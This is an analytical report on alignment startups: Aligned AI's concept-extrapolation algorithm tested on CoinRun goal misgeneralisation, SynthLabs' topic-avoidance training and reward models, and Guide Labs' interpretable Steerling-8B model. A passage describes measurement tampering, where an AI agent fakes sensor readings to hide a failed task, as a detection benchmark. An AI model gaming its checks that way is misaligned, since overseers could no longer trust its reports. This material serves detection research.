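When Aligned AI launched in 2022, one reader asked why companies would buy its product if governments didn't regulate the problem it solved. The company had mentioned technology firms with legal duties on fairness and robustness as possible customers. Rebecca Gorman replied that customers would also want to avoid other consequences of unsafe AI, such as bad publicity and legal settlements. Gorman compared the planned product to the design software engineers use for skyscrapers and bridges, which they would want even without regulations because it helps keep their structures standing.

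Stuart Armstrong had expected labs such as DeepMind and OpenAI to build alignment research into their own systems. Gorman argued that the company was still needed for "everybody else."

Other readers doubted that everyone else would buy alignment separately. One, who suggested bundling it with help on bias and privacy, said companies prefer fewer suppliers because each one means another contract and another outsider with access to valuable algorithms. A second suggested that Aligned AI partner with an established provider so that the company could concentrate on alignment. A third asked which systems the company could currently align and what it would cost.

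Later events support Gorman's view that demand can exist without regulation. OpenAI brought in its assessors after a damaging incident, though no law required it to. But OpenAI is one of the large labs, and Gorman hoped to serve developers outside them, who have mostly received alignment as part of the models they rent. The advice about bundling also looks sound. Contrary Research says Goodfire's early partners saw benefits including faster checks for personal data, a kind of privacy work that businesses were already paying for in 2022.

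## Alignment methods sold to businesses: Aligned AI and SynthLabs

Aligned AI and SynthLabs both set out to sell alignment methods to ordinary businesses. Aligned AI built an algorithm to stop AI systems from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and SynthLabs built tools for adjusting a language model to a company's own preferences. Aligned AI's algorithm did fairly well in a simple video game, but there is no public record of a customer for it.

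### The claim behind Aligned AI

Developers can use examples, scores or written rules to show an AI system what they want, but only for a limited range of situations. The system will later encounter situations in which that guidance has no clear meaning, a problem that Stuart Armstrong calls *model splintering*. For example, a hospital's rule against sharing patients' records is clear enough for a clerk, but it is harder to apply to an AI model that has trained on a million records and might reveal details from them without anyone asking for a file.

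Aligned AI's founders thought value extrapolation was necessary for alignment because any other method would fail in situations its designers hadn't foreseen. They thought it was almost sufficient because a system that could do it would reach the right conclusions from incomplete guidance, so nobody would have to write down human values perfectly in advance. When a reader asked at the company's launch how its work would take account of neuroscience, Armstrong said he hoped an AI could learn such subtleties from observation or published research, without people having to add them by hand.

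There is a strong case that the method is necessary, but the case that it is sufficient depends on there being a right way to extend a value, and often there may not be one. People who agree about the hospital clerk may disagree about the AI model, and data about their past agreement won't resolve that disagreement. An algorithm can find the possible extensions, but somebody still has to choose between them. Armstrong also set a high standard of proof, writing in 2022 that he would want the method to succeed wherever people could test it fully, survive deliberate attempts to break it, and have strong theory behind it for cases too extreme to test.

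The plan to sell "alignment as a service" for limited systems depended on one method helping both a future superhuman AI and, say, a program that sorts photographs. Armstrong acknowledged that the work overlapped with established fields such as robustness and transfer learning, which studies how to reuse what a model has learned on one task for another. The overlap meant that the business had potential customers, because ordinary companies already had the problem, but it also had to compete with partial solutions that university researchers were already giving away.

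### How an agent learns the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and CoinRun then became a standard test of the problem. They distinguished goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence, in which an agent loses its skills in a new setting and runs into obstacles. Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to give the agent robust skills, and a simpler goal that fits the training rewards.

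Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, wrote this down formally. Let R be the intended reward (get the coin) and R′ the substitute (reach the right end). Let π be the agent's behaviour, and let π(R) and π(R′) be the best behaviour for each reward. The agent misgeneralises if:

- on the training levels, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- on the changed levels, π ≈ π(R′), but π is not close to π(R)

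Langosco and colleagues also examined what their CoinRun agents had learned. Each agent had an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let agents pass through that wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from where the critic's estimate was highest. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals, so a developer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent would do.

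Similar failures appeared in other games. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more of them than it could use.

If developers know what is likely to change, they can easily fix the problem by adding a few examples of it to the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. A business that can collect a few such examples and label them correctly has little need for a special algorithm. Aligned AI's product therefore had to be worth buying for businesses that had already encountered new situations but had not labelled them.

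### ACE in the CoinRun test

Aligned AI called its method the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. To test it, Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end. The ACE agent also began on levels of this kind, then continued on changed levels where the coin could be anywhere. It never received a reward there. The procedure had five steps:

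1. On the original levels, the agent recorded which situations earned a reward and which did not. Each record contained two successive images, to show movement, and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
2. The agent explored 50 changed levels, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. This produced at most 2,500 time steps of new experience.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old records and produced two scoring rules. One gave high scores for reaching the right end, and the other for getting the coin.
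4. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each rule and picked the one that showed the correct goal. A choice between two options conveys one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for 100,000 more time steps on changed levels, using the chosen rule in place of a real reward.

A second version, called the prudent agent, skipped the human choice and tried to maximise the average of the two scores.

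The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they ran a baseline program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The baseline got the coin more than half the time because the coin often lay in its path.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline | Share of the remaining gap to 100% that it closed |
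|---|---|---|---|
| Move-right baseline | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| ACE without human feedback | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The agents' behaviour supports the explanation that ACE had changed the goal. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed at the left to avoid monsters, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters could reach the agent.

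### The four-fold improvement

Armstrong and colleagues described the result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. They were comparing the two agents' gains over the baseline, which were 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. The ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels and the standard agent in 59.13%, a relative increase of about 21%. The ACE agent failed in 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent.

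The ratio depends heavily on which baseline the researchers subtract, though subtracting one is reasonable because a coin that an agent hits by accident is no evidence of its goal. If a slightly better move-right program had got 57.50%, the two agents would have gained 14.20 and 1.63 points, a ratio of nearly nine to one. With a baseline of 53.50%, the ratio would have been about three to one. Armstrong and colleagues themselves thought the standard agent's small lead might come entirely from avoiding hazards and getting stuck less often. If so, it had made no progress towards the right goal, and a ratio makes little sense. The difference of 12.57 percentage points between the two agents is a better summary.

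With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels could shift each score by only about half a point. But two agents trained on the same levels can also turn out differently by chance, and Armstrong and colleagues reported one score per agent, with no range across repeated training runs.

The ACE agent also practised on the changed levels for 100,000 steps, and the standard agent didn't. This practice probably explains little of the gap, because only the coin's position had changed and the standard agent had already trained for 2,000 times as long. Giving a standard agent the same practice, with a reward for going right, would still have been useful.

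### The human hint and other limits

The human choice accounted for 6.28 points of the ACE agent's success rate. Kahn reported the 72% score in Fortune without mentioning this hint, and wrote that ACE tested for itself which goal best fitted the new data. He also called the 59% score the previous best for AI software in these conditions, although it came from the standard agent that Aligned AI's researchers had trained for the comparison.

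Supplying one bit takes a person little effort if the images are easy to interpret, such as a cartoon character touching a coin. A rule for approving loans or choosing a medical treatment may have no single picture that shows what it rewards, and a person might choose wrongly. If eight goals fit the training data instead of two, ACE would first have to find all eight, and a person would then need to supply three bits to choose among them.

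The prudent agent avoided this problem in CoinRun partly because its two goals were compatible. It could get the coin on the way to the right end of the level. A warehouse robot with two possible goals, moving a box left or moving it right, could not satisfy both by averaging them, so it would have to ask someone or stop.

Other researchers have tried different approaches to the same failure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes CoinRun agents that can ask a supervisor for help. The burden on the supervisor is measured by the share of time steps on which they ask, so an agent that asked on 5% of the steps in a 1,000-step level would interrupt its supervisor 50 times. ACE needed only one answer before its final training, but it also needed a batch of new experience and further training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*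 (2025) describes a way of choosing training levels that favours those on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a maze game where a mouse must find cheese, these can include levels where the cheese has moved from its usual place, because an agent that has learned the location instead of the goal does badly on them.

Armstrong told Kahn that ACE had made good progress with half as many new levels, and that the company wanted a system that would find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation. That is much harder, because ACE found the second goal by comparing many images in which the coin was not at the right end of the level, and a self-driving car may get only one chance to recognise an unusual pedestrian.

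CoinRun is also only one game, and it was unusually convenient because the researchers knew in advance which two goals they hoped to find. Armstrong and colleagues expected ACE to solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation and thought it could scale to a full solution. Aligned AI kept the algorithm proprietary in 2023, so outsiders could not easily repeat the experiment, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

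### How the published version of ACE works

Aligned AI's researchers and academic colleagues later published the method. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) described a version for sorting images and text into two categories, which was still awaiting a patent. Aligned AI paid for part of the work, and the US National Institute on Aging also supported it.

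Suppose every husky in a set of training photos is standing on snow and every other dog is on grass. A classifier can label all the photos correctly by recognising either huskies or snow. ACE trains two classifiers on these photos, then gives them new, unlabelled photos, including some of huskies on grass. It finds photos on which the two classifiers already disagree a little and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. If this works, one classifier ends up detecting huskies and the other detects snow. A person can then use a few labelled photos to choose between them.

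For each new photo x and each pattern of disagreement g, ACE multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers give to their parts of the pattern:

p(g, x) = p₁(first classifier's answer in g) × p₂(second classifier's answer in g)

If the first classifier gives a photo a 70% chance of being a husky and the second gives it 20%, the probability of "yes, no" is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the probability of "no, yes" is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The photo is therefore a good candidate for the first pattern and a poor one for the second.

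ACE estimates how many photos to select from a lower bound that the user sets on the *mix rate*, Daniels and colleagues' term for the share of new examples on which the concepts truly disagree. If there are 1,000 new photos and the bound is 10%, split evenly between the two patterns, ACE picks the 50 best candidates for each. It trains the classifiers to give opposite answers on those 100 photos and leaves the other 900 alone. It repeats the selection as the classifiers improve, starting with a very low bound and gradually raising it.

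The selection distinguishes ACE from two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT. DivDis, introduced by Lee et al. in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, also learns several possible rules and then uses a small amount of extra information to choose one. Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis works best when the concepts disagree on about half of the new examples. D-BAT works best when they disagree on all of them. In the husky example, a method that pushed too hard for disagreement might force one classifier to label an ordinary husky on snow as either not a husky or not on snow.

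The number of patterns in which at least two classifiers disagree grows quickly as classifiers are added. F yes-or-no classifiers have 2^F − 2 such patterns, so two classifiers have two, five have 30, and ten have 1,022. Most of the experiments Daniels and colleagues reported used two clear human concepts, which are much simpler than the values of a person or a company.

### How well the published version works

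Across six sets of images and text, Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 10% to 100%. ACE with a 10% bound did best when the true rate was also 10%, but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a 50% bound, ACE did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. A customer would therefore need to know roughly how different its new data was, or run many trials to estimate it. The researchers suggested a rule for choosing the bound, but they set its threshold using information about the right answers that a real customer wouldn't have.

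Their results allow a more detailed comparison on Waterbirds, a bird-recognition test that combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds. In this version, most training pictures show birds on the matching background, but a few do not.

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Accuracy on birds in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
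| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE with the higher bound did far better than ordinary training. Its small lead over DivDis on birds was less than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE and DivDis differed much more in recognising backgrounds, which matters for understanding what the two classifiers have learned but may not matter to a customer who only wants to identify birds. With the lower bound, ACE was barely better than ordinary training in the hardest group.

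A separate study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that methods of this type, including DivDis and D-BAT, are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) ACE's adjustable bound partly addresses this problem, but the user still has to find the right setting.

The experiment closest to alignment tested whether ACE could detect *measurement tampering*, in which an AI agent interferes with the sensors that people use to check its work. In one example, the agent must keep a diamond in a vault but could make the sensors report that the diamond was safe after a theft. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on the usual measure of how well a detector separates real successes from fake ones. In a second test, which used written stories, it did substantially better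 than the simpler methods but did not beat the best one. Unlike the competing methods, ACE did not use sensor readings from situations where tampering was possible, so it might help when an agent is clever enough to leave no trace of a failed attempt.

Daniels and colleagues acknowledged that disagreement doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts. Two classifiers can learn to disagree over an irrelevant detail and still perform well on the training data. The public version has a broader scientific basis than the 2023 result, but it doesn't confirm that result because its main results don't include another CoinRun experiment.

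### From ACE to chatbot safety tools

Rebecca Gorman suggested to Kahn that ACE could be used in robotics and content moderation. A robot that had learned to pick up one cup in a simulation might handle other cups in a real kitchen without retraining. EnSpire Oxford said that ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI had all become intellectual property, patents and products for the company, but didn't specify which were patented and which were on sale.

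EquitAI makes a language model produce gender-neutral text. A related algorithm, faAIr, measures and ranks models by their gender bias. In September 2023, EquitAI and faAIr won a prize for reducing algorithmic bias at CogX, a British technology festival, according to a company press release in Silicon Canals, *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*. One reader had advised Aligned AI in 2022 to offer help with bias and privacy, and these products were closer to that than to a general solution for extending human values. Customers could also easily test EquitAI by counting biased sentences before and after using it.

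The company's later tools had even less to do with ACE. In January 2025, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues released free software with their paper *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*. The software uses one language model to screen requests for harmful content before another model answers them.

The company's August 2025 paper, *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025), proposed using a second language model as a chaperone to prevent people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. A *parasocial relationship* is a one-sided attachment, such as a fan's feeling of friendship with a celebrity. After every message, the chaperone checks the whole conversation five times for signs that such a relationship is developing, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If all five answers are yes,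 the system ends the conversation or rewrites the chatbot's reply.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a chatbot flattering its user without such a relationship, and ten showed neither. Claude also acted as the chaperone.

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering conversations wrongly blocked | Other conversations wrongly blocked | Overall accuracy |
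|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five out of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80% |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |

With the strictest rule, the chaperone blocked the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. The perfect score is encouraging, but the test covered very few cases. The chaperone raised no false alarms in 20 harmless conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test was also easier than real life because a Claude model was looking for signs of attachment that Claude had written. Real people may become attached over months and express it less clearly.

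The chaperone would be expensive to run as designed. If every message is the same length, checking all 20 messages five times means reading about 52 times as much text as the conversation contains. Rath and colleagues suggested using smaller models and, under the strictest rule, skipping the remaining votes after one "no", which is enough to prevent blocking. Even if the first vote were always no, the chaperone would still read about ten times the length of the conversation.

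A company that runs a chatbot can understand the chaperone more easily than value extrapolation, especially after reports of users coming to harm. But the chaperone is mainly another developer's model with a set of instructions. A large chatbot company could build its own version in a few days, using its own model and at lower cost. By 2025, Aligned AI was competing in the filter market, where ordinary businesses already had many cheap options.

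### Customers and the state of the company

In August 2023, *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up* (Lev-Ram, 2023) quoted Gorman as saying that the company had "more inbound sales inquiries than we can service". She named no customer. The company had very little money, so a few dozen enquiries could have been more than it could handle, and sending one is free. Lev-Ram also reported that Gorman's team was building an alternative to OpenAI, a model whose concepts would correspond to human ones, but the company's angel round was far too small to fund this.

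Judging by its research papers, the company stayed small. In both the 2023 and the 2025 ACE papers, Armstrong and Gorman were the only researchers who gave Aligned AI as their affiliation. Their co-authors worked at universities or, in one case, at another research company. When the company launched, Armstrong named Oliver Daniels as someone who might help answer readers' questions. By 2025, when Daniels was lead author of that year's ACE paper, he was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Academic partners are a cheap way to continue research, but they are unlikely to provide the sales staff and customer support that a business needs.

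Companies House listed Aligned AI as active in May 2024, with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. Its latest accounts covered 2022, and those for 2023 were due by the end of September 2024. The company was still publishing research in September 2025, and that autumn it announced on Bluesky a podcast hosted by Gorman. The first two episodes were about AI companions and how technology companies present their models to the public. A post on 11 November 2025 linked to commentary on OpenAI's spending plans. None of these posts mentions a sale or a new investor, and it is uncertain whether Aligned AI was still trading in 2026.

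### SynthLabs and a forbidden topic

SynthLabs started with a more familiar kind of product. According to Metz, it planned to help a range of companies steer and customise language models, especially open ones, with partly open-source software. Louis Castricato said the company had already built tools for evaluating models on complex topics. SynthLabs aimed to automate both evaluation and correction so that customers wouldn't need their own alignment researchers.

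An early paper by Castricato, Nathan Lile, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and others shows how this could work. A business may want its chatbot to avoid one topic and discuss another instead. A bank, for example, might want its chatbot to answer questions about a rival's mortgages by discussing the bank's own. In early 2024, telling a model to avoid a topic often failed, because the instruction added that topic to the text the model used to predict its answer. The researchers called this the Pink Elephant problem, after the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant when told not to.

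Their solution, Direct Principle Feedback, begins with artificial conversations in which a user leads the chatbot towards the forbidden topic. Metz reported that the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 to generate the material. A model writes an answer that mentions the topic, then criticises the answer and rewrites it to discuss the permitted topic instead. This produces a bad and a good answer to the same question without a person having to compare them.

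The next stage uses a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. It adjusts the chatbot to make the good answer more likely and the bad answer less likely, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_good ÷ q_good) − log(p_bad ÷ q_bad)])

Here p is the probability that the chatbot being trained assigns to an answer, and q is the probability from the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the chatbot must stay close to the original. Before training, p equals q for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.49 when the good answer becomes ten times as likely and the bad answer a tenth as likely. Training on many topics teaches the chatbot to avoid a topic on request, even one that wasn't in the training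 data.

On the researchers' own test, a relatively small open model with this training avoided forbidden topics about as well as GPT-4. This was commercially useful in 2024 because a company could run the small model itself for much less money. The advantage was unlikely to last. Newer models follow instructions much better, and a business that can get the same behaviour with a one-sentence instruction has little reason to pay for special training.

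The technique can also be applied whether or not avoiding a topic is a good idea. A bank could use it to stop a chatbot from giving unlicensed investment advice, or from mentioning a customer's right to complain. This follows from Lile's aim of letting customers decide what alignment means. Letting each buyer define success makes the product easier to sell than Aligned AI's more general promise, but the result may benefit the buyer at the expense of the chatbot's users.

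### SynthLabs' work on reasoning

Later in 2024, SynthLabs researchers and colleagues at Stanford University worked on *generative reward models*. A conventional reward model gives an answer a single score, which another model learns to maximise. A generative one writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. The researchers trained it on its own reasoning, favouring reasoning that led to the human judge's choice. It was about as accurate as a conventional reward model on familiar kinds of questions and more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

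This work still concerned alignment because its purpose was to predict human preferences. Better performance on unfamiliar questions had also been Aligned AI's goal for ACE. But a model that can reason about which answer is better can also help improve answers in mathematics or programming, where a customer may care only about whether the result is correct.

SynthLabs went further in this direction in 2025 with Big-Math, a free collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, also produced with Stanford researchers. The team selected problems whose final answers a computer could check, so that a model could try each one many times and be rewarded whenever it was right. They removed or rewrote multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options would be rewarded a quarter of the time without learning any mathematics.

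Alignment was hard to sell as a general service because people disagree about what a chatbot should value. Big-Math avoids this difficulty, since people seldom disagree about the answer to an equation. By 2025, AI developers were also spending heavily on reasoning, which made them a more obvious market for SynthLabs' skills than companies that wanted to keep a chatbot off certain topics. The shift to reasoning was gradual, since the company had always worked on automatic ways to score and improve models, but by then its most visible work was helping models solve problems.

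## A language model built to be interpretable: Guide Labs

Guide Labs trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, so that every prediction would break down into contributions from separate concepts, about 33,700 of which have human-readable names. The model performs about as well as some small open models from 2023 and worse than most later ones. Guide Labs has no publicly known paying customers.

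### The case against explaining a model afterwards

Most interpretability researchers start with a finished model. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, compared this to reading tea leaves. Guide Labs argues that explanations added afterwards can mislead because training rewards a model only for predicting well, not for organising its knowledge in a form that people can follow.

Adebayo's main evidence is a test of *feature attribution* methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, such as the pixels around a bird's beak. Adebayo scrambled the last layer of a model that recognises objects, then applied fifteen of these methods to it. Popular methods still produced plausible highlights. An explanation that looks much the same for a working model and a broken one explains little about either model. Adebayo had co-authored a widely cited paper on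 this problem in 2018, but its conclusions were less sweeping than the essay's because only some methods failed its tests.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report, extends the argument to other methods. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect a concept in a model's internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. They can blank out a word to see how the answer changes, but an ordinary model has not been trained on such blanks and may react unpredictably. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the computation behind its answer. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders produce different features when training starts from different random numbers. Even a faithful explanation may depend on chance, because two equally accurate models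 can have contradictory explanations for the same decision.

This evidence shows that explanations added after training can fail, but not that they always do. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire now argues that most neurons in ordinary models are readable, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. If Cammarata is right, there is less need to rebuild models from scratch. Guide Labs could still have an advantage, because its design guarantees some properties that other researchers can only hope to find in ordinary models.

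### How Guide Labs labelled the training text

A model can learn named concepts only if its training text has labels, and nobody had labelled text on the necessary scale. Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to do this in three stages, which Madsen and colleagues describe in detail:

1. A language model from the French company Mistral read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and gave each one tags for its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
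2. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". It discarded incoherent groups, and a language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to apply the resulting labels and annotated about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe subject matter, and science accounts for 38% of the concepts. Only eight labels concern alignment, so the list is much better suited to showing that a model is drawing on a subject such as marine biology than to showing that it is trying to deceive someone.

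Guide Labs also checked whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the words, against 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar but wrong concepts. These are good results for Atlas, but the comparison covered only one in a thousand of the concepts on the full list.

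### The concept layer

In an ordinary language model, a stack of processing layers turns the text into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A final step then converts the hidden state into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B has a *concept layer* between the two, which rewrites the hidden state h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the known concepts, which have labels. The second, u, comes from about 101,000 *discovered concepts*, which the model forms during training without anyone naming them in advance. The residual, ε, is what remains.

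Each concept has a direction, which is a list of numbers that the model learns, and an activation between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. The score for a token y is then:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the activation of known concept i, Kᵢ is its direction, and W_y is the direction for token y. Similarly, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the activation and direction of discovered concept j. The product Kᵢ · W_y is large when the concept raises that token's score and negative when it lowers it. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to a token, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

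Guide Labs trains the model to predict missing text, detect the labelled concepts, rebuild the hidden state from concepts, and keep known and discovered concepts from carrying the same information. Training also randomly blanks out parts of the residual so that the model doesn't depend on it too heavily.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "For the headache, I suggest ..." and must choose between "ibuprofen" and "rest". The numbers are invented:

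| Source | Contribution to "ibuprofen" | Contribution to "rest" |
|---|---|---|
| Pain medication (activation 0.9) | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.70 | 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 |
| Home care (activation 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.00 |
| All discovered concepts | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total score | 3.40 | 1.40 |

If these were the only options, the probability of "ibuprofen" would be e^3.4 ÷ (e^3.4 + e^1.4), or 88%. The table shows that the pain medication concept is the main reason. If a user removed that concept, the scores would become 0.70 and 1.85, and the probability would fall to 24%.

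Removing the concept also raises the score for "rest", because the concept had been lowering it. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, this can make words unrelated to the topic more likely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the words "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their suppression method therefore cancels only positive contributions. In the example, "ibuprofen" would fall to 0.70 and "rest" would stay at 1.40, giving "ibuprofen" a probability of 33%. The full method also pushes the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers, so its total effect is harder to calculate in advance.

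### Writing by filling in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* model, which is trained to restore hidden tokens. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the one it can predict most confidently, and recalculates its predictions for the others. When the block is full, it starts the next one. Guide Labs calls this *causal diffusion* because each block depends on earlier blocks but never on later ones. The model can therefore store and reuse its computations for earlier blocks, as ordinary language models do.

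Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually covers a phrase, and a model that works on a whole block has more options for where to express it. The blanks also help with explanations. Steerling-8B is trained on text with blanks throughout, so it learns to treat them as missing words, and researchers can blank out part of a prompt without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

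### Tracing an output

In its February release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promised to trace any token to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. For the prompt, software gradually changes each prompt token into a blank and measures the effect on the output's score. For concepts, it adds up contributions like those in the example over a whole passage. For training data, it searches an index of about 11 billion passages for those most similar to the output.

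Similarity is much weaker evidence than the other two methods provide. In a March 2026 update to the essay, Adebayo wrote that Guide Labs could find the specific documents that "drove" an output. The technical report, which Adebayo co-wrote, doesn't claim this, because calculating a document's real influence is impractical for a model of this size. The difference matters for copyright, one of the uses Adebayo has proposed. If a publisher claimed that an output was copied from a book, a similar passage in the index would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't prove that the passage caused the output.

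### Benchmark scores

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion of them in the main run. That run used 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it would have cost about $400,000, or 4% of the company's seed round. The estimate leaves out experiments, labelling and salaries, but it shows that a small company can afford to train a model of this size.

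According to the release post, the model performed within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, along with two of the individual results. The computing figures come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the technical report.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
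|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |

The other six models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B's score is about 11% lower. It leads LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of its school maths score. Without that benchmark, Steerling-8B would average 52.9%, behind LLaMA 2 at 54.0% and DeepSeek at 54.6%. Guide Labs added more maths and code in the last 150 billion tokens of training, which raised the school maths score from 14.0% to 44.4%.

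LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model of about the same size. It used roughly twice as much compute as Guide Labs' model and scored ten points higher. The two models also had different training data, so the concept layer may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, this version averaged 33.6%, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA and 55.4% for LLaMA 3.

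In *New Steerling-8B model can trace every single word*, Çelebi (2026) mistakenly reported that Steerling-8B had about 90% of the capability of frontier models. It has roughly 90% of the capability of the small open models in the table. In the updated essay, Adebayo noted that AI systems had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Steerling-8B, by contrast, scored 8% on the hardest maths benchmark in the company's comparison.

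### Does interpretability cost capability?

Comparing models from different companies can't settle this question because they differ in too many ways, so Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models on the same data. Two families were ordinary left-to-right models and two were diffusion models, and one of each pair had a concept layer. The researchers tried several model sizes at each of four computing budgets and measured how well the models predicted unseen text. Together with Steerling-8B, these runs covered about three orders of magnitude of computing.

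The models with concept layers did slightly worse, but the company found no sign that the gap grew with scale. In December 2025, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* described it as a "fixed tax". By June 2026 the company was calling it a fixed offset. The trend among the small models forecast Steerling-8B's prediction error fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. The difference means the model typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability than expected.

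Four measures of interpretability improved with more compute:

- how accurately the model detected labelled concepts
- how well it separated known concepts from discovered ones
- how much of each prediction came through the concept layer
- how closely each concept's name matched the words it promoted

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a larger model mainly helped with detecting and separating concepts, while more training text mainly helped concepts match their names. The company suggests this may be because a larger model has more room to keep concepts apart and more text makes their meanings clearer.

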